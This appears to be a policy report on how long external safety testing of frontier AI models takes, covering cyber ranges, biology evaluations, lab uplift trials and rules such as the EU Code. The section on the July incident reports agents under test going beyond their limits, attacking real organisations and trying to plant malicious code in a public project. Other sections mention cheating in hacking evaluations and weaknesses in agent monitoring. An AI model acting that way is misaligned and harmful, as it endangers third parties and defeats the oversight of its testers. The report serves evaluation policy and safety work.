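The models had no internet access, which put them at a disadvantage compared with a real attacker. The range is also smaller than most company networks and has no cloud systems or real users. This could have made the attack harder or easier, because there are fewer ways in but also less to search through.

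### Newer models and more testing effort

Most of the change between April and December came from newer models. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every attempt it finished. Irregular found large gains between the same two models on its own tests. On a suite that requires a model to carry out an attack from start to finish, the average success rate rose from 27% to 59%. On FrontierCyber, which uses real software and hardware, it rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category. These gains are evidence of fast progress, but they don't show what a longer window would have found in GPT-5.6 Sol.

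The improvement in Mythos Preview also came from a changed model. A rise from three completions in ten attempts to six could easily be chance, but the newer checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower for the first time, so it was probably stronger. According to The Decoder, Anthropic gave this checkpoint to its partners too. AISI's first test had therefore measured a weaker model than some users later received, and more days with the first checkpoint would not have fixed that.

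Only the gains from larger token budgets come from more testing effort. A short testing window can affect only these gains, and only to the extent that it forces testers to use smaller budgets.

The two kinds of gain are hard to separate completely, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. One recent model's time horizon rose from about 40 minutes at 2.5 million tokens to about four hours at 50 million. Testers who compared it with an older model at the lower limit would underestimate the difference, even if that limit was adequate for the older model. AISI found that the trend in time horizons over the past year was about 60% steeper at the higher limit.

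GPT-5.6 Sol's failure on Zero Energy may be another case of hidden ability. Thesis9 reports that, according to AISI, the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. AISI tested the model after its public release, with no release deadline to meet, and still could not rule out that it was able to do the task.

### The pause after the July incident

An agent that attacks a simulated network for many hours must also be kept inside the simulation. In late July 2026, AISI was comparing an old range with a new one in 122 attempts by seven models. In ten of those attempts, agents took action against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, and a human maintainer rejected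 it. AISI found no resulting harm.

AISI had left internet access open so that agents could download tools, as a human attacker would. Its general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. Staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert and disabled internal access to the most capable models. In some runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task without going beyond its limits. This explains only part of the behaviour, which also occurred in runs with correct instructions.

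Just over nine weeks passed between the incident and the announcement on 1 October that most evaluation activity could resume, about three times as long as METR's longest disclosed window. Any model released in August or September could have gone without AISI's riskiest hacking tests, however many days of access its developer offered.

By October, AISI had made the three changes it had promised. Staff must now justify internet access for each test instead of granting it by default, and network controls limit what an agent can reach. Monitoring can flag or block an action while the test is running. AISI also reviews each test's design on the assumption that a capable model may go beyond its task, and checks that the model can solve the task by the intended route.

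Testers do some of this work once, between releases. The rest takes time in each window, though AISI does not seem to have published how much. If agents can't download tools freely, testers have to install them in advance, and an agent may fail only because it needs a tool nobody thought of. If a monitor wrongly stops a 40-hour attempt after 30 hours, the team loses more than a day. Infrastructure faults can also cut long attempts short, as happened with GPT-6 Astra's twelfth attempt at Zero Energy. A biology question set needs almost none of these precautions, because the model only answers questions and has no network to escape from.

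But the new measures don't have to slow a well-prepared test much. Six weeks after AISI resumed testing, it ran GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy with the internet off and completed all twelve attempts within four days.

### When a few attempts are enough

The November test is also the best evidence that a short window can be enough to show that a model is dangerous. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest success took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. That one attempt proved that the model could compromise a hardened network under the test conditions. The model succeeded in all twelve attempts, which implies a success rate of at least 78% at 95% confidence. Another month of testing would hardly have changed the conclusion that it could do so reliably.

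A less reliable model is easier to miss. If Mythos Preview's true success rate on The Last Ones was 30%, its rate in the first test, the chance of seeing at least one success depends on the number of attempts:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 3 | 66% |
| 5 | 83% |
| 10 | 97% |

A team that could run only three attempts would have had about a one in three chance of concluding that the model couldn't finish the range. Running ten attempts at once takes little longer than running three, so the team would have needed more capacity on the developer's servers, but not necessarily more days.

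People also have to confirm that a success is real. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. On Zero Energy, the people checking can't compare the agent's route with a planned one, because AISI didn't plan one. They also have to work out how much a setup error helped the agent, which may take longer than the attempt itself.

AISI finished so quickly in November because it had already spent five months building the range and had a version of the model without cyber safeguards. The model was also strong enough to succeed on every attempt. AISI still calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", because success on every attempt doesn't reveal the limit of the model's ability.

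Finding that limit will require harder ranges, and AISI has said it plans to include active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks. If people defend the networks, they will have to be present while the agent works, so twelve attempts as long as GPT-6.2 Astra's median would take about 185 hours of defenders' time, even with only one defender per attempt.

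## Eight days of biology testing on GPT-5.5

Biology testers can do a lot in a week, at least when they test knowledge. SecureBio had access to two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.5 for eight days, from 2 to 9 April 2026. It ran four question sets and two suites of agentic tasks, and measured how well the model distinguished dangerous requests from harmless ones. Three of its scientists also spent about 22 hours in total talking to the checkpoints. OpenAI had switched off the separate filters that block risky biology requests, but the checkpoints could still refuse them. OpenAI published its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) on 23 April, two weeks after SecureBio's access ended.

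### The four question sets

The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions, some with images, and focuses on laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. Each question has four to ten statements, and according to OpenAI, a model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false one. Random guessing would succeed about one time in 16 at best. Two more sets use the same format, one on general molecular biology and one on work with especially worrying human pathogens. The fourth set, World-Class Bio, has 96 questions on knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. The model answers these in its own words, and a rubric lists what an answer must and must not contain.

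*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gives expert averages for three of the sets. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except AI and help from colleagues.

| Question set | GPT-5.5 checkpoint | Experts' average | Questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 52.0% | 22.2% | none |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 56.2% | 32.5% | none |
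| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 64.7% | 31.0% | 0.1% |
| World-Class Bio | 53.2% | – | 4.9% |

Experts usually answered only some of the questions. The checkpoint beat every expert except one specialist, who answered only two World-Class Bio questions.

SecureBio gives a margin of error of 0.3 points for the virology score. That must reflect chance differences between its ten or more runs, because the choice of questions adds much more uncertainty. If the model got each question either always right or always wrong, a different set of 322 similar questions would typically move the score by nearly three points. Repeating the same test for another week would have told SecureBio almost nothing new.

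Experts outscore models on some sets of biology questions. In OpenAI's own test of 108 open-ended questions about mistakes in published laboratory protocols, GPT-5.5 and the other models tested all scored below the expert baseline of 54%.

### Why a week was enough

SecureBio had done most of the work before April. Its AI team tripled in size in 2025 and made building evaluation tools a central focus, according to *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026). The virology test cost an estimated $0.4 million, according to METR (2026). Thirty-six virologists took it to provide an expert baseline, and SecureBio can compare every later model with their results.

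Running the questions takes hours. Ten runs of the virology test and World-Class Bio produce 4,180 answers. If the model reasoned at length and took five minutes per answer, and 100 answers could run at once as in the hypothetical budget, SecureBio would have them all in about three and a half hours. Marking adds little time, because even the World-Class Bio answers are short and already have a rubric.

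The conversations took more effort per finding. The three scientists spent twenty-two hours on them in total, or about one working day each. They saw the model plan experiments much as a postdoctoral researcher would, and in one case it largely reproduced the design of a study not yet published. They also saw it misread a paper and defend the mistake until someone pointed it out, which the question sets would not have revealed. A longer window would have let them cover more topics, but it would not have changed how the model handled virology, where it refused so often that two of the scientists had trouble finding the limits of its knowledge.

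SecureBio did not systematically test whether a determined user could get around the model's safeguards. It does not attribute this to a lack of time, but such a test may well need more than a few days because testers have to keep inventing new approaches.

### Faults that can survive a quick test

Testers can use a program to count outright refusals within the first hour, but only the developer can supply a version that doesn't refuse. SecureBio asks developers for versions without safety filters or safety training. It received a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol, but for GPT-5.5 it reports only that the external filters were off.

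Partial refusals take longer to assess because a person or another model has to read the replies to see what information the model provided. On one agentic planning task, the GPT-5.5 checkpoint included a refusal statement in every run, but it often went on to research an "alternative" that met many of the original task's criteria. Counting these runs as failures understates what the model can do, and excluding them would have left SecureBio with no data on that task.

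Format errors usually show up in the first small batch, but the wording of a question can change the score even when the test runs correctly. One of OpenAI's own tests gives GPT-5.5 five candidate proteins, only one of which binds to a target, without telling it how many bind. The model solved 0.4% of these problems at least once in four attempts. If credit depends on naming the right protein and no other, picking one at random each time would solve 59%. The model was apparently naming none or several, so it would probably do much better if OpenAI told it the number. OpenAI withheld the number to prevent shortcuts and to reflect how rare true binders are.

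Leaked questions are another risk, because a model that saw the answers in training will look more knowledgeable than it is. SecureBio keeps some questions entirely private and regularly checks whether models do worse on them. Running these questions also takes hours at most.

If a late checkpoint arrives before the testing window closes, the tester only has to run the questions again. SecureBio ran its question sets on the later of its two checkpoints. But OpenAI said this checkpoint still differed slightly from the model it released, and SecureBio planned to repeat the tests on the public version.

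The released model may have differed meaningfully from the April checkpoint. OpenAI's later system card for GPT-5.6 lists GPT-5.5 at 59.7% on World-Class Bio, 6.5 points above that checkpoint, and doesn't explain the gap. Refusals can't explain all of it, because excluding them would raise the April score to about 56% at most. The released model may have been better, or SecureBio may have changed its settings or its marking. If the model changed, SecureBio could not have found this out in its eight days of testing.

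### How much extra elicitation adds

The evidence on how far better elicitation raises biology scores is thin. No published comparison seems to change only the prompt on one of SecureBio's question sets. The available comparisons mostly involve different versions of a model or different ways of counting refusals:

| Change | Test | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI's biochemistry test | 32.3% | 39.3% |
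| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.2 Pro | World-Class Bio | 56.2% | 63.2% |
| Counting GPT-5.4's refusals as correct answers | OpenAI's test of practical know-how | 65% | 83.8% |
| One reply to several rounds with tools | DRYLAB-Bench, several models | 0.359 | 0.475 |

The Pro versions use more computing power for each answer, and both gained about seven points. But the GPT-5.2 Pro score has a margin of error of 3.8 points, so the true gain could be much smaller or larger.

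Refusals made the biggest difference. The 83.8% for GPT-5.4 is a ceiling, because it assumes the model would have answered every refused question correctly. OpenAI's expert baseline of 80% lies between the ceiling and the 65%, so a tester who saw only one of these scores would have placed the model above the baseline or well below it, depending on which one they saw.

The last row comes from *DRYLAB-Bench* (2026), which tests how well models choose mutations in biological sequences. The gain from tools and extra rounds ranged from almost nothing (0.004) to 0.207, depending on the model, so a tester can't safely assume that a new model will gain as much as the previous one did. Choosing mutations is a design task, so it may also benefit more from tools than factual questions do.

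A scaffold seems to add little to scores on pure knowledge tests. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the model scored about 54%, 60% and 68% on three of the question sets without OpenAI's Codex scaffold. The best results OpenAI lists for any setup are 53.5%, 60.0% and 68.3%, so Codex can't have raised these scores noticeably.

Sampling can matter too, as it did for o1 on cloning questions. But GPT-5.5 already scored about 24 to 34 points above the experts' average on three of the sets, so a seven-point gain would not have changed SecureBio's main finding. Elicitation matters more when a score is near a threshold or when refusals have lowered it.

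Further training takes longer than a typical testing window. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 further for biology and drug research, and published the *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) for the resulting model on 3 June, 41 days after the card for GPT-5.5. OpenAI found that the new model did better than GPT-5.5 on beneficial biology tasks, often with fewer tokens. A test of GPT-5.5 in April could not measure what specialised training would add.

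### Whether knowledge helps people in a laboratory

The main weakness of a quick knowledge screen is that it doesn't test the practical work of making a pathogen. METR points out that knowledge tests were more useful for ruling out danger when models still did worse than experts. Now that models beat experts on most of these tests, a high score doesn't show how much a model would help someone do that work.

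The largest public laboratory trial so far tested this with novices. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions to work on harmless tasks that stand in for the steps of making a virus. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to choose.

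Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial couldn't rule out a sizeable effect in either direction. The 95% confidence interval runs from about a quarter of the completion rate without AI to 2.6 times that rate.

The partial results favoured AI somewhat. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, and the AI group got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. A statistical model that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the uncertainty interval included no benefit. The AI models were least useful for cloning, where they often gave participants incorrect DNA sequences or reagents. Both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource.

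In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 30 superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts to predict the results. According to METR, the outcome surprised most of them, and several lowered their estimates of the current risk.

Zhang and colleagues found a much larger effect when the work was done entirely on a computer. They gave 57 novices biology problems from eight test suites, with up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Ten people without science backgrounds answered the written questions over two months, and 47 with science backgrounds and programming experience did the coding tasks, usually one each. AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The study's headline figure of 4.16 times is an odds ratio. On the virology test, novices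 with AI scored 27.7%, above the experts' average, and those without it scored 5.1%.

Novices using AI often did worse than the models alone. On the molecular biology questions, they scored 25.3%, while the best model by itself scored 49.2%. Some probably distrusted correct answers or didn't know what to ask for. Uplift studies therefore have an elicitation problem too, because a person, like a scaffold, can fail to get the most out of a model. METR notes that 40% of those with AI in the laboratory trial never uploaded an image, although images might have helped the models spot mistakes.

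Both studies used models from 2025, and the newest systems are far more capable. Still, the gap between the two results is a reason not to treat a score on a question set as a measure of what a novice can do in the lab. Neither study tested trained biologists, so the gap doesn't show that the risk is low for them.

The laboratory trial could not have fit into a testing window of the usual length. Each participant had up to 156 hours of sessions, or nearly four full-time working weeks, and cells take days to grow no matter how many staff a tester hires. Preparation took much longer. A team of four worked on the trial for more than a year, at a total cost of $1.9 million. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running.

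METR proposes running such trials about every six months, with several models in each, and using them to check what the quick tests mean. This would work when a developer can still tighten safeguards after a release, but not for a model whose weights are public, because nobody can withdraw it. An evaluator could also prepare the laboratory and recruit participants in advance, but the eight weeks of laboratory work would still be longer than any testing window disclosed since autumn 2024.

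### Agents that do biology on a computer

Agentic biology tests fall between the question sets and the laboratory. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* points out that agents can increasingly carry out some biological design work by themselves. When they can, the user's skill matters less, and tests need to measure whether the agent can finish the work.

SecureBio's main suite for this is *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026). In its three tasks, an agent designs DNA fragments, tries to get a sequence past the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders, and writes a program for a laboratory robot. The agent can run code and use biology software, and a program marks the result. The human baseline took 175 hours. Experts with programming experience had up to five hours per task and averaged between 20% and 33%. Every model tested beat the median expert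 on the tasks it didn't refuse. The experts might have done better with their usual design tools, since the tasks required them to write code.

ABC-Bench is marked automatically, so it is quicker to run than many agentic tests. Developers use it too, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) includes two of its tasks. But SecureBio still ran into the usual difficulties of agentic testing during its eight days with GPT-5.5. The checkpoint reasoned well about biology but sometimes submitted programs with simple indentation errors. It also wholly or partly refused 23% of the attempts at the task about suppliers' checks.

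Refusals limited the results more on ABLE, SecureBio's suite of nine protein design tasks. The checkpoint refused so often on most of them that SecureBio could draw few conclusions, even though it ran each task at least 20 times, compared with ten for other models. If a model refuses 90% of the time, 20 runs leave about two to analyse. A tester can add more runs, but the ones in which the model complies may not be typical.

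Reading the transcripts adds to the work. ABC-Bench has up to ten variants of each task, so running everything ten times would produce up to 300 transcripts, and 20 runs of each ABLE task would add 180. Five people spending 15 minutes on each transcript would need three working days to read them all. Liu and colleagues used a language model to find refusals in transcripts, which saves much of that time, though people may still have to look for broken tools and careless mistakes.

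Careless mistakes can hide a lot of ability. Liu and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini write programs for a real laboratory robot. Whenever a program failed to load, a person showed the model the error message, and the model fixed the error in one try. All three experiments then assembled the DNA correctly. The model had done worse in the simulated version of the task, and Liu and colleagues suspect that it didn't always check its work with the simulator. Three experiments are not many, but the worse result in simulation looks like the kind of spurious failure METR warns about. Testers could have corrected it by making the agent check its program before submitting.

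Two months after the GPT-5.5 test, the results for GPT-5.6 Sol showed that a tester's findings can depend heavily on which version they receive. The safeguarded version refused the task about suppliers' checks outright, while the railfree version set a new record on it. The two versions were much closer on ReproBAIT, in which an agent rebuilds a published biological AI tool from the scientific paper. The safeguarded version recovered 82% of the original tools' performance and the railfree version 85%.

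ReproBAIT counts as a biology test because the tools involved are for biology, but its tasks are machine-learning engineering, much like METR's tests of AI research. Testers can expect the same problems with long runs, scaffolds and repairs. Liu and colleagues say their benchmark's main limitation is that agents can do most of its tasks by writing code. Future tests that go beyond coding will probably be harder to mark automatically, and so slower.

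As with o1, how much a short window limits an evaluation depends mainly on the kind of test. Multiple-choice questions about hacking would also fit into a day, and a long protein-design project would be as hard to fit into three days as a cyber range.

The value of extra testing time still differs between cyber and biology because the harmful work takes place in different settings. A hacker works on a computer, so a cyber range can come fairly close to a real attack, and a few more days on it can reveal abilities that matter outside the test. Making a biological weapon requires handling cells and equipment, which even the best agentic test leaves out. Extending SecureBio's window from eight days to three weeks would have helped with the agentic tasks and conversations, but three weeks would still have been too short to find out whether GPT-5.5 makes a novice more likely to succeed in a laboratory.

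## Rules and standards on how long testing should last

A set of biology questions takes hours to run, a hard cyber range takes days, and a laboratory trial takes weeks. The written rules mostly don't account for these differences. The European Union's code for AI developers gives a single figure of 20 business days for most tests, and a US order of June 2026 allows up to 30 days for models that are good at hacking.

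### The European Union's 20 business days

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", but it is vague about what that means in practice, as the think tank CSET points out. A Code of Practice, finished in July 2025, fills in the details. Its chapter on safety, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), deals with testing in an appendix. (GPAI stands for general-purpose AI.)

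Under the appendix, developers give testing teams enough time to design or adapt their tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results. For most of the risks and most ways of testing, it treats 20 business days or more as long enough.

The appendix introduces this figure with the words "For example", so it is an illustration of enough time, not a strict minimum. The appendix also doesn't specify when the period starts. If a developer counted the days an evaluator spent designing tests before receiving the model, the evaluator could have less time with the model itself.

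The EU's figure of 20 business days is four weeks, longer than any testing window disclosed since autumn 2024. GPT-5's window came closest, and would reach 20 business days if it were counted up to the release instead of METR's first findings. METR had ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5, half the EU's figure.

The Code also covers some of what determines how much testers can do in a day. Testing teams should have enough computing power for long runs, parallel runs and reruns, and enough engineering support to fix bugs and refusals that artificially lower scores. Where appropriate, they should also get the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. In the hypothetical time budget, extra capacity of this kind removed most of the eleven and a half days of agentic testing, so testers can do much more in 20 days with these resources than in 20 days on a slow shared connection.

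Testers have to draw out the model's abilities at least as well as the relevant misusers could, and this elicitation standard is more demanding than the number of days. In a separate part on protecting models from theft, the Code describes a typical non-state threat as roughly equivalent to ten experienced hackers spending several months and up to €1 million on one operation. A small team of testers with four weeks would struggle to match the effort of a group like that if it used a model for an attack.

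### Signatories and exceptions

Signing the Code is voluntary. A developer that doesn't sign must still meet the AI Act's requirements but can do so in another way. The safety chapter covers models with systemic risk, which, according to CSET, the EU currently defines as those trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The full *Code of Practice* (2025) states in its opening that, even for signatories, following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

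Signatories can skip outside testing in two situations, one of which is when they can't find a qualified evaluator despite searching early and promptly notifying any they identify. The Code's example of such a search is a public call open for 20 business days. A developer that finds no evaluator has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. A 20-business-day search followed by a test of the same length would take eight weeks, so a developer that wants both has to start searching well before the model is ready.

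The other exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed or already on the market when the Code came out. The Code sets three conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the old one on relevant "light-weight benchmarks", apart from minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.
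- No known difference between the models, for example in their design or safeguards, would materially increase the risk.

The exception applies to one risk at a time, so a developer might skip outside tests for biology and still need them for hacking. Whether a model qualifies depends partly on quick tests, which are less reliable for agentic abilities. If the new model has trouble with its tools, as the early version of o1 did, it may score below its predecessor and seem to qualify. The developer is supposed to leave a wide safety margin for such errors.

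### What the EU has enforced

The European Commission's AI Office has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. It can request information, get access to models to run its own evaluations and require developers to reduce risks. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Commission still regards technical discussions with developers as its "first tool of choice".

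The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk got additional questions. By mid-October the office had also sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents, in which their agents hacked outside organisations. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said the AI Office's requests covered "external evaluation" among other issues, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which quotes Euronews. Questions about testing windows would fit under that heading, but none of these accounts mentions any.

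*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), relaying a Bloomberg story, reports that formal investigations of the two companies could open in December or January. The Commission's position on 6 December was that it had only sent requests and was assessing the replies. Any case would first have to settle whether the Act applies, because it exempts research and the incidents happened during testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the same doubt. No public case has examined whether ten business days, or three, are too few.

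### AEF-1 and novel systems

AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets "minimum operating conditions" for external evaluations. It apparently specifies 20 business days for substantially novel systems, the same length as the EU. According to Charnock and colleagues, it also requires enough technical access to assess the features under test, and recommends giving evaluators the developer's test results and known weaknesses where relevant.

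Tying the length of testing to how novel a model is makes some sense. A new kind of model such as o1 can need weeks of engineers' work on elicitation alone, while two weeks of testing in total may have been enough for an incremental model such as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

But someone has to decide whether a model is novel before anyone has tested it properly, and the developer, who knows the most about it, has a reason to want a short test. Small updates can also matter. The newer checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview completed a cyber range that the first had failed to complete, yet it would hardly have counted as a novel system.

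### Executive Order 14409

The US approach focuses on hacking. Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, provides for voluntary access to a model for up to 30 days before its release to trusted partners. It applies to models that meet a classified cyber benchmark. The government finalised a framework for this in August but had not published it by 10 September.

If the order's 30 days are calendar days, they include 20 to 22 weekdays, almost the same as the EU's figure. But the EU's figure is "at least" and the American one is "up to", so a developer that gave access for only three days would be within the American limit.

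The order selects models by how well they hack, which fits the evidence that agentic tests need more time than question sets. But it would not cover a model with worrying knowledge of biology and modest hacking skills, and AI research ability doesn't trigger it either.

Because a benchmark result triggers the order, someone has to run the benchmark before anyone knows whether the order applies. A rushed run with a poor scaffold or a small token budget could place a capable model below the threshold. The benchmark is classified, so outsiders can't check how much elicitation it involves.

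### When one government tests first

In September 2026, news outlets reported that the US government had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let US agencies test new models before AISI did. Accounts of the request differ. According to The Straits Times, it would have left AISI with no testing window. If US agencies only wanted to go first, AISI could still have had some time to test after them.

Anthropic declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. OpenAI let AISI test GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November, but Washington may have dropped its request by then, so the testing doesn't show that OpenAI resisted the request.

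A queue is costly when the release date is fixed. Suppose a developer has a near-final model 28 days before launch, and the second tester works to the hypothetical budget, in which one round of agentic testing takes just under four days:

| Days the first tester takes | Days left for the second | Rounds of agentic testing that fit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (both test at once) | 28 | 7 |
| 14 | 14 | 3 |
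| 20 | 8 | 2 |
| 28 | 0 | none |

These figures leave out setup, repairs and writing, so the real numbers would be lower. A question set would fit into every window except the last. If two testers each had the EU's 20 business days, one after the other, the developer would need eight weeks.

If two governments test a model at the same time, neither has to wait, but they may have to share a limited connection to it. If they take turns, the second may benefit from a checkpoint closer to the released version and, if the two share their findings, from a list of faults that the first has already fixed.

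### Time to consider the results

These figures all concern the time for running tests. Under STREAM, the reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues propose for chemical and biological tests, developers should state how much time their safety teams, or whichever staff are most relevant, had to consider the results before release.

A developer meets the minimum by saying anything about how long it spent considering test results before release. For full credit, it has to give a rough figure, such as a date range or a number of days. McCaslin and colleagues give an example in which a company finishes its tests on 23 December, its testing team discusses the results from 1 to 15 January and makes a recommendation, and the company releases the model on 25 January. They see leaving only hours or days for this stage as a sign of haste.

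STREAM grades the reporting of tests rather than their quality, so a company that allowed one afternoon for testing and disclosed it would get full credit. Disclosure is still useful because outsiders can object to a published figure. The figure would also add information that a testing window doesn't provide, such as how long a company spent on the findings. SecureBio's access to GPT-5.5 ended two weeks before the release, but this doesn't show when OpenAI received the findings or how long its staff spent on them.

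Under STREAM, developers should also describe their elicitation in detail. The sample answer includes the team's size and the time spent (six full-time researchers over eight weeks). A reader could compare that with the eight days SecureBio had.

The standard currently covers only benchmarks in chemistry and biology, not uplift studies or red-teaming. McCaslin and colleagues started with these fields partly because experts seem to agree more about thresholds in them than in many others. They expect the standard to be relatively easy to extend to hacking and AI self-improvement. The question about time would apply there unchanged, and it may matter more, since staff have to work out how a setup error or a cheating agent affected the score.

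### The argument for longer windows

Charnock and colleagues make the fullest case for longer windows in their January 2026 paper. They argue that evaluators given one to three weeks can often find only obvious vulnerabilities, using basic prompts, public benchmarks and existing tools. Evaluators usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones, build a scaffold for the particular model or rerun failed tests in that time. With 20 business days or more, they can do these things and take more samples, which makes the results more accurate and gives others better reason to trust them.

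The evidence that longer testing helps comes mainly from evaluators' own statements, such as the US and UK institutes' remark that a longer period would have given clearer conclusions about o1. The argument also depends on the number of testers staying the same, so that more days means more hours of expert work. Hiring more people could therefore provide some of the same benefit. Only steps that must happen in sequence need more days regardless of staffing, and agentic tests have far more of these than question sets do.

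Charnock and colleagues concede that developers have to assign staff to oversee the outside testers for longer, and that releases may be delayed. They also concede that the model may change during the 20 business days, leaving the tested version too different from the one the developer releases.

When a model is still changing, testers usually start early and repeat the tests on the final version. In the hypothetical budget, repeating a question set takes half an hour, and repeating the agentic tasks takes nearly four days. If a new checkpoint arrived three days before launch, a biology team could redo its question sets, but a hacking team could redo only some of its tasks. A longer window therefore helps hacking testers most if the developer also stops changing the model early enough for them to repeat all their tasks.

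Deeper access to a model can partly make up for a short testing window. For example, evaluators who can see the probabilities a model assigns to its possible next words need fewer samples for a reliable estimate. This probably helps more with multiple-choice questions than with tasks that take an agent hours. Charnock and colleagues also warn that evaluators typically need more time to use extra access, and that one kind of access can't fully replace another.

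One proposal sets out three levels of access for evaluators, with the deepest for models whose abilities have jumped. The length of testing hardly varies between them, with at least 20 business days for the lower two and more than 20 for the highest. Even a minor update would get 20 days, which is hard to reconcile with the proposal's description of the lowest level as giving evaluators "minimal time", too little to rerun tests. The 20 days may come from the EU's Code rather than from an estimate of what a minor update needs.

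### Continuous assessment inside the developer

Some risks depend on how a company uses its models internally, often long before a release. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends that independent evaluators assess these risks continuously, working inside the company with access like an employee's.

Charnock and colleagues chose continuous assessment over testing of a fixed or flexible length because AI is progressing so fast. This lets evaluators follow changes, look into new concerns and check whether earlier fixes still work. The evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every quarter, and a serious incident or a major change would prompt a separate investigation. Where a company can't yet manage continuous assessment, Charnock and colleagues would accept periodic reviews of flexible length as a temporary measure.

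The two pilots so far were short. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents that had broken into Hugging Face. They had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since committed the company to an ongoing arrangement. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has also promised independent evaluators employee-like access.

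Continuous assessment would remove the deadline for evaluating how a company monitors and restricts its internal agents and how well its models are aligned. It wouldn't replace tests of whether a new model can take over a company network or help a novice grow a virus. It could shorten the preparation for those tests if evaluators already inside the company knew its tools and how its models tend to behave.

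### One length for every test

| Rule or proposal | Does the length depend on the domain? | Does it depend on the kind of test? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code | In principle, but with one figure for most risks | In principle, including the method's novelty, but with one figure for most methods |
| AEF-1 | Apparently on the system's novelty instead | Apparently on the system's novelty instead |
| Executive Order 14409 | Yes, only hacking ability triggers it | No |
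| STREAM (McCaslin and colleagues) | Sets no length and covers only chemistry and biology | Sets no length and covers only benchmarks |
| Access levels (Charnock and colleagues, January) | No | Slightly, with more time for experimental methods |
| Embedded assessment (Charnock and colleagues, September) | Continuous, for risks from internal use | Continuous |

The best argument for setting one testing length for all three areas is that a model has one release date. Hacking, AI research and biology teams can work at the same time, so the developer has to wait for the slowest test needed for the release decision. If that test takes four weeks, giving the biology team four weeks as well does not delay the release. A single length also leaves less room for argument about which category a test belongs to.

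Twenty business days is reasonable for today's ordinary agentic tests. In the hypothetical budget, three rounds take eleven and a half days, which leaves at least eight for setup, repairs and writing. A question set needs far less than 20 days, but a laboratory trial needs far more, since one took eight weeks after preparation was complete.

The figure will probably become too short as tasks get longer. If each attempt took a week instead of eight hours, three rounds would take 21 days to run, even with unlimited computing power. Another seven and a half working days of reading would bring the total to more than four weeks before any repairs. If attempts lengthened as fast as METR's time horizons have been growing, they would reach a week in about 16 months. It could take longer, because newer models sometimes finish the same task sooner, as GPT-6.2 Astra did on Zero Energy.

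A rule based on the kind of test would work better than separate lengths for hacking and biology, because each domain includes both quick and slow tests. The rule could allow a few days for question sets. For agentic tests, it could require at least three full rounds of running the test, reading the results and fixing problems, however long those take. Laboratory trials would follow their own timetable between releases. The Code already asks developers to match the time to the risk and the method, so the EU could add such figures without changing that principle.

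## What a release decision can rest on after a short test

A developer that has just received its outside testers' findings has to decide how much weight they can bear. The main cases from hacking, AI research and biology compare as follows:

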